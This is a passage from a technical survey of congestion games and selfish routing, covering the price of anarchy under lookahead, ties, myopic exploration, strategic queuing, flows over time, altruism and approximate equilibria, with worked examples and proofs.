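| 3 | r | s | t | 5.5 |

With k = 2, player 1 expects player 2 to take t, where the delay would be 2, rather than share s, where it would be 3. But player 2 foresees that player 3 will use t and double the delay there, so she joins player 1 on s. Player 1 doesn't predict this because player 1 looks ahead only to player 2's move, not player 3's. With k = 3, player 1 foresees player 2's choice and takes r, and the outcome is optimal.

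In this game every extra step of foresight helps, but in the network where one driver blocks the other, increasing k from 1 to 2 raises the total delay from 6.02 to 7.

### Why ties cause trouble

Groenland and Schäfer show the effect of ties with two travellers who share an origin and destination. The metro takes 6 minutes. The only bike takes 3 minutes with one rider and 5 with two. Whoever takes the bike then walks either a short path of 1 minute or a scenic one of 2 minutes.

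Traveller 1 decides first. If she takes the bike, traveller 2 needs 6 minutes by metro, or 5 + 1 = 6 minutes by sharing the bike and taking the short path. Because these times are equal, traveller 2 can plan any reply to each kind of walk, including the following.

| Traveller 1's choice | Traveller 2's reply | Traveller 1's time |
|---|---|---|
| Bike and short path | Shares the bike | 6 |
| Bike and scenic path | Takes the metro | 5 |
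| Metro | Bike and short path | 6 |

Traveller 1's best choice is now the scenic path, although she only wants to arrive early. The outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, because traveller 2 takes the metro and traveller 1 could save a minute by switching to the short path. Greedy play would have led to an equilibrium, with traveller 1 taking the bike and the short path and traveller 2 either sharing the bike or taking the metro.

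Traveller 1's choice of path does not affect traveller 2's own time, so a strict preference could not depend on it. If the metro took 5.9 minutes, traveller 2 would always take it, and if it took 6.1 she would always share the bike. In both cases traveller 1 would take the short path. Only an indifferent player can reward or punish an earlier choice that does not affect her. The greedy drivers in the √n construction do the same when they decide whose road to share. The first player also has to guess correctly how an indifferent successor will decide, because she cannot calculate it.

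Ties have a similar effect when jobs choose machines in turn. *Sequential solutions in machine scheduling games* (2024) shows that the sequential price of anarchy grows at least linearly with the number of players if they can break ties arbitrarily. But an authority that chooses which job moves next based on earlier decisions can lead the jobs to an optimal schedule. A comparison therefore has to specify who controls the order.

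### Networks where foresight changes nothing

Foresight has no effect on total delay in extension-parallel networks if all drivers share an origin and a destination and there are no ties. Groenland and Schäfer prove that the outcomes for every k are then exactly the Nash equilibria. Extension-parallel networks are built from single roads by placing two such networks side by side or by adding one road in series. The metro and bike form one.

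The proof for full foresight uses a special property of these networks. If every driver but one is on a best response and that driver switches to hers, the others still have no reason to move. Suppose the first driver looked ahead and ended up wanting to switch routes. Switching would produce an equilibrium, and she could have reached an outcome with the same routes by choosing the better one at the start, so she would not have chosen the worse one.

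These tie-free games have only one equilibrium, apart from which player takes which route. With affine latencies, its total delay is at most 4/3 times the optimum.

Foresight can still affect who gets the faster route. Suppose three drivers choose between roads with latencies of x and x + 0.5 minutes, where x is the number of drivers on the road. Two end up on the first road with a delay of 2 minutes, and one on the second with a delay of 1.5. If the first driver anticipates only one successor, she takes the first road, because it would be faster if there were only two drivers in total. If she anticipates both, she takes the second road and saves half a minute. The total delay is 5.5 minutes in both cases. With full foresight and no ties, the first driver on an extension-parallel network always has the smallest delay.

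Ties can take this advantage away. If both roads have latency x and the number of drivers is odd, the later drivers can make the first driver's road the more crowded one, whichever she picks.

Greedy play and full foresight can stop being equivalent when a trip involves two successive choices. In an example by Groenland and Schäfer, three drivers each choose between two roads for the first half of a trip and two for the second, with latencies that are not affine and leave no ties. Greedy play and full foresight lead to different equilibria. The total delay is 15.5 in both, but foresight reduces the first driver's delay from 4.1 to 3.1. For symmetric games in general, Correa and colleagues leave open whether the sequential price of anarchy has a constant bound when there are no ties.

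### Lookahead among players who can move again

In the models so far, each player moves once. Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta (2012), in *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing*, study players who may move repeatedly, as in chess, where a program searches a few moves ahead and searches again after each reply. A k-lookahead equilibrium is an outcome in which every player's current choice is best for her when she takes the next k − 1 moves into account. She may assume that the next player to move is the one who would hurt her most, or that the next player is chosen at random. When k = 1, these equilibria are Nash equilibria, whereas Groenland and Schäfer's model with k = 1 gives greedy play.

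Backward induction guarantees that players who each move once reach some outcome, but a lookahead equilibrium need not exist. Bilò, Fanelli and Moscardelli found games with no such equilibrium for k = 2 when chance picks the next player, even though every player chooses one resource from the same list.

Mirrokni and colleagues prove that with k = 2 and affine latencies, total delay stays within a constant factor of the optimum, both at equilibrium and on average over long random sequences of moves. A calculation for equilibria shows why one step of foresight does limited harm. It assumes that every latency is x and that each player judges a choice by her delay after the most harmful single move by another player. The loads are zₑ in the lookahead equilibrium s and yₑ in the optimum o.

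If she switched to her optimal choice, the load on each of its resources would be at most zₑ + 1, and the other player's move could add at most 1 more. If she stays, a move by another player might reduce her delay. Averaged over the n − 1 others, though, the reduction is at most a fraction 1/(n − 1) of her delay, and the most harmful move is at least as bad for her as the average one. Adding up over all players gives

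(1 − 1/(n − 1)) · C(s) ≤ Σₑ yₑ(zₑ + 2) ≤ (16/5)C(o) + (1/5)C(s).

The second step uses 5y(z + 2) ≤ 16y² + z², which holds for all non-negative whole numbers y and z. With 100 players the ratio is at most 4.05, and the bound approaches 4 as n grows. This bound is weaker than 5/2, but it is still constant because a single reaction changes each load by at most 1. Drivers who follow the wasteful master plan do so because they expect many successors to react.

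Mirrokni and colleagues find that the effect of foresight varies widely between types of game. When two firms compete by choosing how much to produce, looking one move ahead raises output by 12.5% and the total benefit to society by 5.5%. In a class of resource-sharing games, myopic players always come within a constant factor of the optimum, but players who look one move ahead can do arbitrarily badly.

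### The cost of computing foresight

A myopic driver can easily find the fastest route through current traffic. But Correa and colleagues prove that computing a subgame-perfect outcome is NP-hard, even for two drivers with the same origin and destination. An efficient method for computing it would also solve many problems for which no efficient method is known.

The proof extends the idea of blocking to a network with one narrow road for each vertex of a given graph, where low-cost links join the roads of neighbouring vertices. If the first driver leaves any narrow road unused, the second will take it and slow her down on a road they both need. To keep the second driver on the direct road, she has to drive along every narrow road, and she wants the lowest-cost route that does so. Computing the cost of that route would determine whether the graph has a path that visits every vertex exactly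 once, which is a classic NP-hard problem. An ordinary equilibrium of the same game is easy to compute.

Paes Leme and colleagues showed that the problem is PSPACE-complete for an arbitrary number of players. It is therefore as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

Groenland and Schäfer argue that limited lookahead is more realistic than full foresight because backward induction over a fixed number of moves is efficient. The induction is efficient when each player has a short list of choices. In a road network, however, the number of routes can be exponential in the size of the network, and with two drivers k = 2 is already full foresight, so even one step of lookahead can be NP-hard to compute.

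## What does myopia cost when present choices change future conditions?

Myopia can do far more harm when a choice made now affects the delays that later players face. The bounds for repeated play assume that every round starts afresh, which is reasonable for a morning rush hour because Monday's traffic jam clears before Tuesday. The assumption fails in at least two ways. A driver who tries a road with uncertain delays gathers information that helps later travellers, and a queue that forms now may still be there when those travellers arrive.

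Drivers who ignore the value of information can incur a total cost about twice the optimum, or more, even on parallel roads. Routers that choose servers by their immediate success can need twice the capacity a coordinator would need. For drivers who reroute according to current queues, no constant bounds the worst-case ratio.

### Too little exploration

Navigation apps such as Waze and Google Maps learn about roads from the drivers who use them, and they recommend the route that is fastest now. Li and Duan (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop Learning for Dynamic Congestion Games*, model the consequences with one safe road, whose delay ℓ₀ never changes, and M risky roads. A group of drivers arrives in each time slot. In the linear case, the delay on a risky road develops as

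next delay = α · (current delay) + delay added by the current users.

An existing jam persists or grows in bad conditions, where α is at least 1, and shrinks in good conditions, where α is below 1. Nobody observes α directly, but drivers on the road report whether they met a hazard such as black ice. The platform uses these reports to update its estimate of how likely bad conditions are, and it gets no reports from a road that nobody uses.

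A driver's cost is the expected delay on her road plus the number of drivers who choose it in the same slot. The full model also adds a penalty for unreliable reports, which is negligible in the worst case below. Myopic drivers compare only the current slot's costs. The optimum minimises the total cost over all slots, with costs t slots ahead discounted by a factor of ρᵗ, where ρ is below 1. Within one slot, the drivers play an affine congestion game on parallel roads, where the price of anarchy is at most 4/3. Any greater loss must come from the effect on later slots.

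Suppose the delay on an unused risky road is multiplied in each slot by α, which is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The road's expected delay starts just high enough to deter every driver, which is about ℓ₀ if ℓ₀ is large compared with the number of drivers. Since α averages 1, the expected delay never changes while the road is unused, and myopic drivers never try it. Yet after ten slots the road is clear with probability 1,023/1,024. Its expected delay is still about ℓ₀ only because there is a 1/1,024 chance that the delay has grown to 1,024 times its original size. A few drivers sent to check the road would almost certainly find it clear, but no driver gains on average by checking.

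Li and Duan derive their bound from a case like this. Myopic drivers have a delay of ℓ₀ in every slot. A planner instead sends the first group to the risky roads, at an expected delay of about ℓ₀ each, and they almost certainly find the roads clear. Later groups follow them. Even if conditions are bad in every slot from then on, the delay takes some number k of slots to climb back to ℓ₀. It climbs faster and faster, so its average on the way is at most ℓ₀/2. Over k slots, the delays of one driver per slot add up to kℓ₀ under myopic play and to at most

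ℓ₀ + (k − 1) · ℓ₀/2 = (k + 1) · ℓ₀/2

under the planner. The ratio is at least 2k/(k + 1), which is 1.82 for k = 10 and 1.98 for k = 100. It approaches 2 as ℓ₀ grows relative to the number of drivers per road, because k then grows too.

Li and Duan describe this as a price of anarchy greater than 2, although the formula stays just below 2. The estimate is cautious because it assumes that bad conditions never improve and that delay rises linearly, when it actually stays low for most of the climb. The worst case may therefore be well above 2.

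*To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games* (Li and Duan, 2025) studies a related model in which at most one driver arrives per slot, with probability λ. The price of anarchy in this model exceeds 1/(1 − ρ^{1/λ}), where ρ is the discount factor, so it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. If a driver arrives in every slot and ρ is 0.99, the lower bound is 100. This is the same ratio as if myopic drivers suffered a delay of 1 in every slot, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − ρ), and the planner's drivers suffered it only once. When many drivers arrive together, they tend to spread over several roads even without a planner, which narrows the gap.

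Myopic drivers can also explore too much. If they think hazards are unlikely, they crowd onto a risky road and leave a jam for the next group, whereas a planner would keep some of them on the safe road. Li and Duan prove that myopic drivers overuse the risky road when their estimate of the hazard probability is below a threshold and underuse it when their estimate is above that threshold.

Underuse can make a false belief permanent. In one of Li and Duan's simulations, the safe road has a delay of 100 and the risky one an expected delay of 110. Drivers believe conditions on the risky road are bad 66% of the time, which makes α average 1.007, so the road seems to be getting slightly worse. In fact, conditions are bad only 45% of the time and α averages about 0.70. Myopic drivers never discover this because they underuse the risky road, while under the optimal policy the belief converges to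 the true value.

Hiding the traffic information from all drivers can make the ratio infinite, because drivers who rely on long-run averages may all choose a badly jammed road. Li and Duan propose hiding the information from some drivers and giving the others randomised recommendations. They give a bound of 5/4 for this scheme.

Li and Duan's ratio of 2 cannot be compared directly with 5/2 to show that neglecting exploration is less harmful than ordinary selfish routing, because the two results measure different things. The 5/2 theorem gives the exact worst case for all affine games and compares outcomes of a single game. Li and Duan's ratio is a lower bound for parallel roads and compares discounted costs over an unlimited future. It is more useful to compare it with 4/3, the worst-case ratio for the same drivers within one slot.

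### Routers that compete for servers

Computer networks often resend packets that fail to get through, so congestion now adds to traffic later. Gaitonde and Tardos (2020), in *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems*, study routers that each hold a queue of packets. In each step, router i receives a new packet with probability λᵢ and sends its oldest packet to a server of its choice. Server j tries to process only the oldest packet it receives and succeeds with probability μⱼ. Unprocessed packets return to their queues.

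The system is stable if the expected queue lengths stay below some fixed limit forever. Apart from some borderline cases, a coordinator can achieve this exactly when, for every k, the combined success rate of the k best servers exceeds the combined arrival rate of the k busiest routers. Gaitonde and Tardos ask how much more capacity the system needs if each router selfishly learns where to send its packets. They assume that over long stretches each router has almost no regret, meaning it clears about as many packets as it would have at the best single server.

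Twice the coordinator's capacity is enough. To see why, suppose that at the end of a long stretch of time, k routers still have old packets, meaning packets from before a certain date. Let Sⱼ be the number of packets that server j could have processed during the stretch, and Xⱼ the number of old packets it did process. In the other Sⱼ − Xⱼ steps when it could have processed a packet, server j received no old ones, so any of the k routers would have had priority there. If such a router has no regret, it must therefore have cleared at least Sⱼ − Xⱼ packets across all servers, and all of them were old, because routers send their oldest packets first.

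Pairing each of the k routers with a different one of the k best servers and summing over the pairs shows that at least ΣSⱼ − ΣXⱼ old packets are cleared. The number cleared is also at least ΣXⱼ, since the servers processed that many. These two bounds add up to ΣSⱼ, so the larger is at least half of ΣSⱼ. If half the servers' combined capacity exceeds the rate at which packets arrive at the k routers, a large backlog of old packets shrinks. The full proof also allows for chance fluctuations and small amounts of regret.

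The factor of 2 cannot be lowered. Suppose ten routers each receive a packet in 11% of steps. One server always succeeds, and nine others each succeed 9% of the time. If all the routers always use the fast server, each clears a packet in about 10% of steps. A router that switched to a slow server would clear one in 9%, so no router has regret. But 1.1 packets arrive per step on average and only one leaves, so the queues grow forever. The total capacity of 1.81 is about 1.65 times the arrival rate, and in larger versions of this example that ratio approaches 2 while the queues still grow.

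The result depends on serving the oldest packet first. If servers choose at random among the packets they receive, routers with little traffic can crowd the best servers and keep busy routers from clearing their queues. Gaitonde and Tardos construct n-router systems that are unstable under this rule, even though a coordinator could handle on the order of n^{1/3} times the traffic.

### What regret misses

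A second paper by Gaitonde and Tardos, *Virtues of Patience in Strategic Queuing Systems* (2020), shows that a router can do better in the long run by accepting some regret. Two routers each receive a packet in 51% of steps. The fast server always succeeds, and the slow one succeeds 49% of the time. If both routers always use the fast server, each clears a packet in half of the steps, slightly more than the 49% it would clear by switching to the slow server. But on average 1.02 packets arrive per step and only one leaves, so both queues grow.

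Suppose the first router instead sends 5% of its packets to the slow server. While both queues are long, the fast server still clears a packet in every step, and the slow server clears another 0.05 × 0.49, or about 0.025, on average. The total of about 1.025 exceeds the arrival rate, and both queues stay bounded.

The first router benefits because its choice changes which router has priority later. When it uses the slow server, the second router has the fast server to itself and clears its oldest packet. The first router's packets are then more likely to be the older ones when the routers next compete.

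Regret does not capture this benefit because it compares servers while holding the age of every waiting packet at its actual value. The later successes count in favour of the fast server, where they occurred, although sending packets to the slow server helped cause them. The first router therefore has regret even though its queue is shorter. Measuring regret over a longer period would not help, because the comparison still leaves out how a different choice would have changed the packets' ages.

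To model patience, Gaitonde and Tardos let each router commit to fixed probabilities of using each server. Each router chooses the probabilities that minimise the long-run growth of its own queue, given the other routers' probabilities. The system is then stable at every Nash equilibrium if it has e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the capacity that a coordinator needs.

This bound is also the best possible. Suppose there are n identical routers and n identical servers, and every router chooses a server uniformly at random in each step. A given server receives no packet with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which tends to 1/e as n grows. About 37% of the capacity therefore goes unused, and the system needs 1/(1 − 1/e) = e/(e − 1) times as much capacity as it would with a coordinator, who would send each router to a different server. Patience lowers the required capacity from 2 times to about 1.58 times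 the coordinator's, and the remaining excess comes from collisions between independent routers, which patience does not prevent.

Both factors measure extra capacity, as the double-traffic theorem for selfish routing does, whereas 5/2 is a ratio of delays. If capacity is even slightly too low, the backlog grows without limit and no finite ratio can describe the delay. The theorems guarantee bounded queues when capacity is sufficient, but not near-optimal waiting times.

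### Drivers who follow current delays

A queue on a road can also remain after the drivers who caused it have left. In the standard model, developed by the economist William Vickrey, each road has a fixed travel time and a capacity. When traffic arrives faster than the capacity allows, a queue forms at the entrance. Graf and Harks (2020), in *The Price of Anarchy for Instantaneous Dynamic Equilibria*, study drivers who follow live traffic information and each have a negligible effect on traffic. At every junction, a driver takes the route that would be fastest if all queues stayed as they are now. When everybody does this, traffic is in an instantaneous dynamic equilibrium.

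Such drivers can go round in circles. Graf and Harks give an example with two starting points, A and B, and one destination.

| Road | Travel time in minutes | Capacity per minute |
|---|---|---|
| A to the destination | 3 | 1 |
| A to B | 2 | 2 |
| B to the destination | 1 | 1 |
| B to A | 1 | Enough for all who use it |

Three units of traffic leave A during the first minute. The direct road and the route through B both take 3 minutes, so one unit goes direct and two head for B. During the second minute, four units start from B and take the road to the destination, where a queue of three units forms.

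When the traffic from A reaches B, the road ahead takes 4 minutes, including 3 of waiting. Going back to A and taking the direct road would also take 4 minutes. One unit joins the queue. The other returns to A, so its drivers arrive 6 minutes after they first set out. The last drivers arrive at minute 7, compared with minute 6 if everybody had taken the direct roads. Total travel time is 25 instead of 22. If drivers had predicted the queue at B, more of them would have taken the direct road from A.

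The loss here is small, but no constant bounds it in general. Let U be the total amount of traffic and τ the sum of all roads' travel times when there are no queues. Assume that travel times and capacities are whole numbers. Graf and Harks prove that if all drivers share one destination, the price of anarchy is at most of order U · τ. They also construct networks where it is at least of order U · log τ. Both results hold whether the social cost is total travel time or the time at which the last driver arrives.

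In the lower-bound construction, most of the traffic circles a large ring whose exits have low capacity. Two phases alternate. In the first, the main group goes around the ring once and loses a little traffic to each exit. In the second, the traffic that has left forms queues on the exit paths that make the exits look slow each time the main group passes, so the group keeps circling without losing more traffic. The optimum bypasses the ring and reaches the destination in constant time. With several destinations, drivers can circle forever and the ratio is infinite.

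These bounds depend on the amount of traffic, while the 5/2 theorem holds for any number of players. The models of delay also differ, because an affine latency depends only on how many players use a road, whereas a queue's length depends on when they arrive. The queue grows as long as players arrive faster than the road can take them.

### Drivers who predict the queues

Drivers with perfect foresight choose the route that will be fastest given the queues they will meet on each road. The resulting equilibrium is a Nash flow over time. Unlike players who use backward induction, each driver is too small to affect others' choices, and so only has to predict delays correctly.

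The price of anarchy depends on how performance is measured. Graf, Ritter and Vargas Koch (2026), in *Long-term Behavior of Nash Flows over Time with Tolls*, report that Koch and Skutella found it to be unbounded for throughput, the amount of traffic that gets through. Correa, Cristi and Oosterwijk (2019), in *On the Price of Anarchy for flows over time*, proved that it is exactly 4/3 on parallel roads when measured by the time at which the last driver arrives. By the same measure, it is exactly e/(e − 1) on general networks if a planner can reduce the rate at which traffic enters. This is the same number as for patient routers, but here it is a ratio of completion times.

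Correa and his co-authors hoped to remove the condition on the inflow. They showed that the bound of e/(e − 1) would hold for every network with one origin and one destination if a fixed amount of traffic never took longer to reach its destination when it entered the network faster. Chen, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Network Topology That Excludes Braess's Paradox and Maintains Monotonicity*, extended the class of networks for which this monotonicity conjecture holds, but Correa found a counterexample for general networks in 2026. Dahlmeier, Paschmanns and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Steady-State Travel Time of Nash Flows over Time*, note that the conjecture is still open for series-parallel networks. The counterexample does not refute the bound, so a constant bound may still exist for general networks.

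Predictive drivers do not need extra capacity to keep queues bounded. If traffic enters at a constant rate that the network can carry, the queues stop changing after a finite time. Graf and colleagues show that with tolls, drivers who pay can overtake those who do not, and the queues may keep changing forever, although they stay bounded if the network has some spare capacity.

Even without tolls, a brief surge can leave a permanent queue. Dahlmeier and colleagues describe a network in which traffic from several routes reaches the last road at the same time and briefly exceeds its capacity. Afterwards, traffic arrives at exactly the rate the road can handle, so the queue never shrinks and every later driver waits in it. Any increase in that road's capacity, however small, would eventually clear the queue.

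With finitely many drivers, different equilibria can lead to very different queues. *Dynamic Atomic Congestion Games* (2016) presents networks with n junctions in which the worst equilibrium has n − 1 times the optimal cost, while the best equilibrium is optimal. In some networks, queues that exist at the start lower the long-run cost at equilibrium, a dynamic version of Braess's paradox.

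## What changes when players are altruistic, tolerate small losses or act in groups?

With affine latencies and finitely many myopic players, altruism can raise the price of anarchy from 5/2 to 3. Players who take less account of one another than selfish players do can lower it to about 2.155. If every player tolerates a delay up to 10% above that of their best alternative, it rises to about 2.89. If groups can switch together, some bad equilibria disappear, but the price of anarchy stays at 5/2 and some games have no stable outcome.

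### Altruism among a few players

An altruistic player adds a share α of everybody else's delay to her own. She minimises

Cᵢ(s) + α · Σⱼ Cⱼ(s), summed over the other players j,

where α lies between 0 (selfish) and 1 (fully altruistic). A fully altruistic player minimises the social cost, which still counts each delay once.

In *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014) show that if all players have the same α, the worst-case ratio in affine atomic games is exactly

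(5 + 4α)/(2 + α).

In congestion games with affine costs, the price of anarchy rises from 5/2 for selfish players to 3 for full altruists. The bound also holds for altruists who use no-regret learning. Caragiannis and colleagues had derived the same bound earlier for pure equilibria.

The three-player game that reaches 5/2 also reaches 3 for full altruists if each h resource has latency 2x instead of x.

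| Outcome | Player 1's delay | Other two players' combined delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody makes the first choice | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Everybody makes the second choice | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| Player 1 alone returns to her first choice | 8 | 19 | 27 |

A selfish player would leave the bad outcome, because returning to her first choice cuts her delay from 9 to 8. An altruist has no reason to move, because her return would add as much to the others' delay as it took off her own. When all three players are altruists, they therefore stay where they are, at three times the optimal delay.

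Chen and colleagues attribute the higher ratio to altruists accepting more outcomes as stable, since a move can affect many other people. This explanation is incomplete, because altruism also destroys some equilibria. Suppose two drivers share the narrow road of latency x, and the wide road always takes 2. A selfish driver is indifferent between staying and leaving. An altruist leaves, because her own travel time stays at 2 while the other driver's falls from 2 to 1.

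The known guarantee is weaker when players differ in altruism. For a mixture of full altruists and selfish players, Chen and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy is at most 7, but they do not show that any game reaches this bound. Such games have pure equilibria when latencies are affine. For general latencies, Hoefer and Skopalik show in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* that pure equilibria often do not exist and that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard.

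Altruism does help when each player uses one resource and all players have the same options. The worst ratio for pure equilibria is then 4/(3 + α), which falls from 4/3 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1. Both conditions matter. If players have different lists of single resources, the ratio can again come arbitrarily close to (5 + 4α)/(2 + α). The improvement also disappears when players randomise. If m players each pick one of m identical resources at random, each player is indifferent between the resources, however altruistic she is. The expected total is 2m − 1 and the optimum is m, so the ratio approaches 2 as m grows, at every level of altruism.

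### Altruism among negligible drivers

When each driver is negligible and all share the same α, altruism always improves the bound. On a road with latency ax + b and traffic f, an altruist perceives a delay of (1 + α)af + b. Applying the variational inequality to these perceived delays, and then moving the altruistic terms to the right, gives

C(f) ≤ Σₑ [(1 + α)aₑfₑgₑ + bₑgₑ − αaₑfₑ²] ≤ C(g) + ¼(1 − α)² · C(f).

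The second step uses (1 + α)fg ≤ g² + ¼(1 + α)²f². The ratio is therefore at most 4/(3 + 2α − α²), the value Chen and colleagues obtain. This bound is 4/3 for selfish drivers, about 1.07 for α = 1/2 and 1 for full altruists.

A mix of altruistic and selfish drivers can do worse than selfish drivers alone. Suppose there are three parallel roads, and half the drivers are fully altruistic and half are selfish.

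| Road | Delay with traffic x | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x | Everybody |
| 2 | Always 1.99 | Altruists |
| 3 | Always 1 | Selfish drivers |

If the altruists behaved selfishly, they would all take road 1, the others would take road 3, and everybody would have a delay of 1. But an altruist counts both her own delay of 1 on road 1 and the delay of 1 that she causes others, for a total of 2, so she prefers road 2. Selfish drivers from road 3 then take her place, which keeps road 1's delay at 1. Every altruist ends up with a delay of 1.99, no selfish driver is better off, and the average delay rises from 1 to 1.495.

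In *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Brown (2020) proves that on series-parallel networks with affine latencies, a mixture of selfish and altruistic traffic can have up to 1.5 times the total latency of all-selfish traffic. The possible increase is largest for an even split and shrinks to zero as the traffic becomes all selfish or all altruistic. For polynomial latencies of degree p, the maximum ratio is 1 + p/2.

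The harm in the three-road example depends on which drivers may use which roads. Hill and Brown (2024) show in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* that replacing selfish drivers with altruists never raises the total delay in a series-parallel network if every driver may use every route.

### Counting the other players at less than full weight

In affine atomic games, altruism has the same effect as overestimating the load caused by others. If every latency equals the load x, a player who shares a resource with k others has a delay of 1 + k there and adds 1 to each of their delays. An altruist who gives weight α to that added delay therefore acts as if the delay were 1 + (1 + α)k.

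Kleer and Schäfer (2017), in *Tight Inefficiency Bounds for Perception-Parameterized Affine Congestion Games*, let players judge it at 1 + ρk for any ρ ≥ 0, while the social cost still uses the true delays. Selfish players have ρ = 1, and altruists have ρ between 1 and 2. For ρ between about 0.625 and 2, the price of anarchy is

(4ρ + 1)/(ρ + 1).

| Weight ρ on the others' load | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
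|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 2.155 | 2.013 |
| 1 (selfish) | 2.5 | 1.577 |
| 2 (full altruism) | 3 | 1 |

The original three-player game shows why a lower weight ρ helps. In the bad equilibrium, each player uses three resources and encounters another player on two of them. Her first choice has only two resources, but she would have three encounters there. She therefore compares 3 + 2ρ for staying with 2 + 3ρ for switching. These are equal for a selfish player (ρ = 1), but at ρ = 0.625 they are 4.25 and 3.875, so she returns to her first choice.

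Players who ignore too much congestion crowd onto whichever resource would be fastest when empty, and the ratio grows without limit as ρ approaches 0. To see where the balance lies, let z and y again be a resource's loads in the equilibrium and the optimum. Kleer and Schäfer's proof rests on the inequality

y(1 + ρz) − z(1 + ρ(z − 1)) ≤ ((4ρ + 1)/3) · y² − ((ρ + 1)/3) · z².

At an equilibrium the left side adds up to at least zero over all resources, which gives the bound. As in the selfish case, the two sides are equal when y = 1 and z is 1 or 2. When loads are large, only the quadratic terms matter, and with z = ky the inequality requires

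(4ρ + 1) − 3ρk + (2ρ − 1)k² ≥ 0.

The inequality holds for every k when ρ is at least 2/(3√3 − 2), or about 0.625. At that weight, it becomes an equality at k = 2 + √3, and below it, the inequality fails for heavily crowded resources. The ratio at that weight is 1 + 2/√3, or about 2.155, and no other weight gives a lower ratio. The exact worst case for smaller positive weights is still open.

A planner can produce the same behaviour with tolls. Dividing 1 + ρk by ρ gives the true delay, 1 + k, plus a constant (1 − ρ)/ρ, which is about 0.6 at the best weight. A fixed toll of 0.6aₑ on each resource therefore makes selfish players behave as if ρ were 0.625. The resulting price of anarchy matches the 2.15 that Chandan and colleagues computed for the best constant tolls. They also found a value of 3 for tolls equal to the delay each player causes others, which matches the value for full altruists.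 However, the table shows that the fixed toll makes the best equilibrium worse.

If players care more about others than about themselves, ρ exceeds 2 and the worst ratio is ρ + 1. The earlier game in which two drivers can each detour over the other's road reaches this ratio if the side roads have constant latency ρ. If both take the detour, each is delayed by 1 + ρ. Returning to her own road, which the other driver is using, would also seem to take 1 + ρ, so neither switches.

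### Altruists who know the optimum

In these bad equilibria, players avoid delaying others in their current positions, even if those positions are not optimal. Bilò and Vinci, in *Enhancing the Efficiency of Altruism and Taxes in Affine Congestion Games*, suppose instead that someone announces an optimal outcome. Each player minimises her actual delay plus the delay she would add to the others if those others all followed the announcement. Every pure equilibrium is then optimal.

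The proof is short when all latencies are x. Suppose player i considers switching from sᵢ to oᵢ. Each resource she would leave has a delay of z and is assigned to y others, so it costs her z + y. Each resource she would join would have a delay of z + 1 and is assigned to y − 1 others, which again makes z + y. Resources in both choices cancel. Since she does not gain by switching, the sum of zₑ + yₑ over sᵢ is at most the sum over oᵢ. Adding up over all players gives

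Σₑ zₑ(zₑ + yₑ) ≤ Σₑ yₑ(zₑ + yₑ), and so Σₑ zₑ² ≤ Σₑ yₑ².

The left side is the social cost of s, and the right side is that of the optimum. ∎

The result holds only if players give the two delays equal weight. If they give the added delay more than 5/7 of the total weight, the worst ratio is higher than for selfish players, and it is unbounded if they ignore their own delay. Somebody must also find the optimum to announce. If the announced outcome has ξ times the optimal cost, the bound is multiplied by ξ.

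### Tolerating small losses

Real drivers often keep a familiar route even if another is slightly faster. An outcome is an ε-approximate equilibrium if no player's delay is more than 1 + ε times what she would have after switching alone. In *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games*, Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis extend the classical bounds to such outcomes. The proofs barely change. Each equilibrium inequality gains a factor of 1 + ε on its right side, so for finitely many players

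C(s) ≤ (1 + ε) · [(5/3)C(o) + (1/3)C(s)],

and the ratio is at most 5(1 + ε)/(2 − ε). This is exact for ε up to 1/3. For negligible players, the same change gives 4(1 + ε)/(3 − ε), which is exact for ε up to 1.

| Tolerance ε | Negligible players, worst | Negligible players, best | Finitely many players, worst | Finitely many players, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 | 1.333 | 2.5 | 1.577 |
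| 10% | 1.517 | 1.254 | 2.895 | At most 1.491 |
| 33⅓% | 2 | 1.125 | 4 | At most 1.323 |

Tolerance makes the worst stable outcome worse, but it also gives a planner who can propose outcomes more stable ones to choose from. At ε = 1, the optimum is stable. Full altruists would stay there because no move lowers total delay, and the cost they assign to each choice is between one and two times its true delay. A selfish player at the optimum can therefore never cut her delay by more than half.

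The guarantee improves if players would lose substantially by moving. Hill and colleagues measure this with the stability margin S, the sum of what each player would lose by switching alone to her choice in the social optimum, divided by the social cost. With affine latencies and no tolls, the proof of the 5/2 bound then gives 5/(2 + 3S), which is 2.17 for a margin of 10%. Hill and colleagues also use a linear program to get bounds that cover tolls and are tighter for some latencies.

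### How far a little tolerance can move traffic

Comparing approximate equilibria with the optimum doesn't isolate the effect of tolerance, because the bounds approach 4/3, not 1, as ε goes to zero. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) compares them with exact equilibria in nonatomic games. For polynomial latencies of degree d and small ε, total latency can fall or rise by a fraction of about √(dε), regardless of the size of the game. A tolerance of 1% can change the total by about 10% with affine latencies and 20% with degree 4.

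They illustrate this with a chain of Pigou networks, each with a narrow road of latency x and a wide road of latency 1. With ten in a row, selfish drivers take every narrow road and have a total delay of 10. Suppose a navigation app divides the traffic into ten equal groups and sends each group along the wide road at a different stage. Every narrow road now carries 0.9 of the traffic, so each driver's delay is

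9 × 0.9 + 1 = 9.1.

The fastest available route uses all ten narrow roads and takes 9. Each driver's route takes about 1.1% longer than that, but 9% less time than before. She spends 0.1 more than she needs to at one stage and saves 0.1 at each of the other nine. In a single Pigou network, the same tolerance can lower total travel time by only about 1.1%.

For affine latencies, a short argument shows that the saving cannot exceed √ε. Let f be an exact equilibrium and h an approximate one, and let D be the total delay of f when delays are fixed at their values in h. Since h is an approximate equilibrium, C(h) ≤ (1 + ε)D, so R = C(h) − D is at most εD. Suppose h costs less than f. If R ≥ 0, then D ≤ C(h) < C(f), so R ≤ εC(f). If R < 0, the same bound is immediate.

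 The variational inequality for f gives a lower bound on R:

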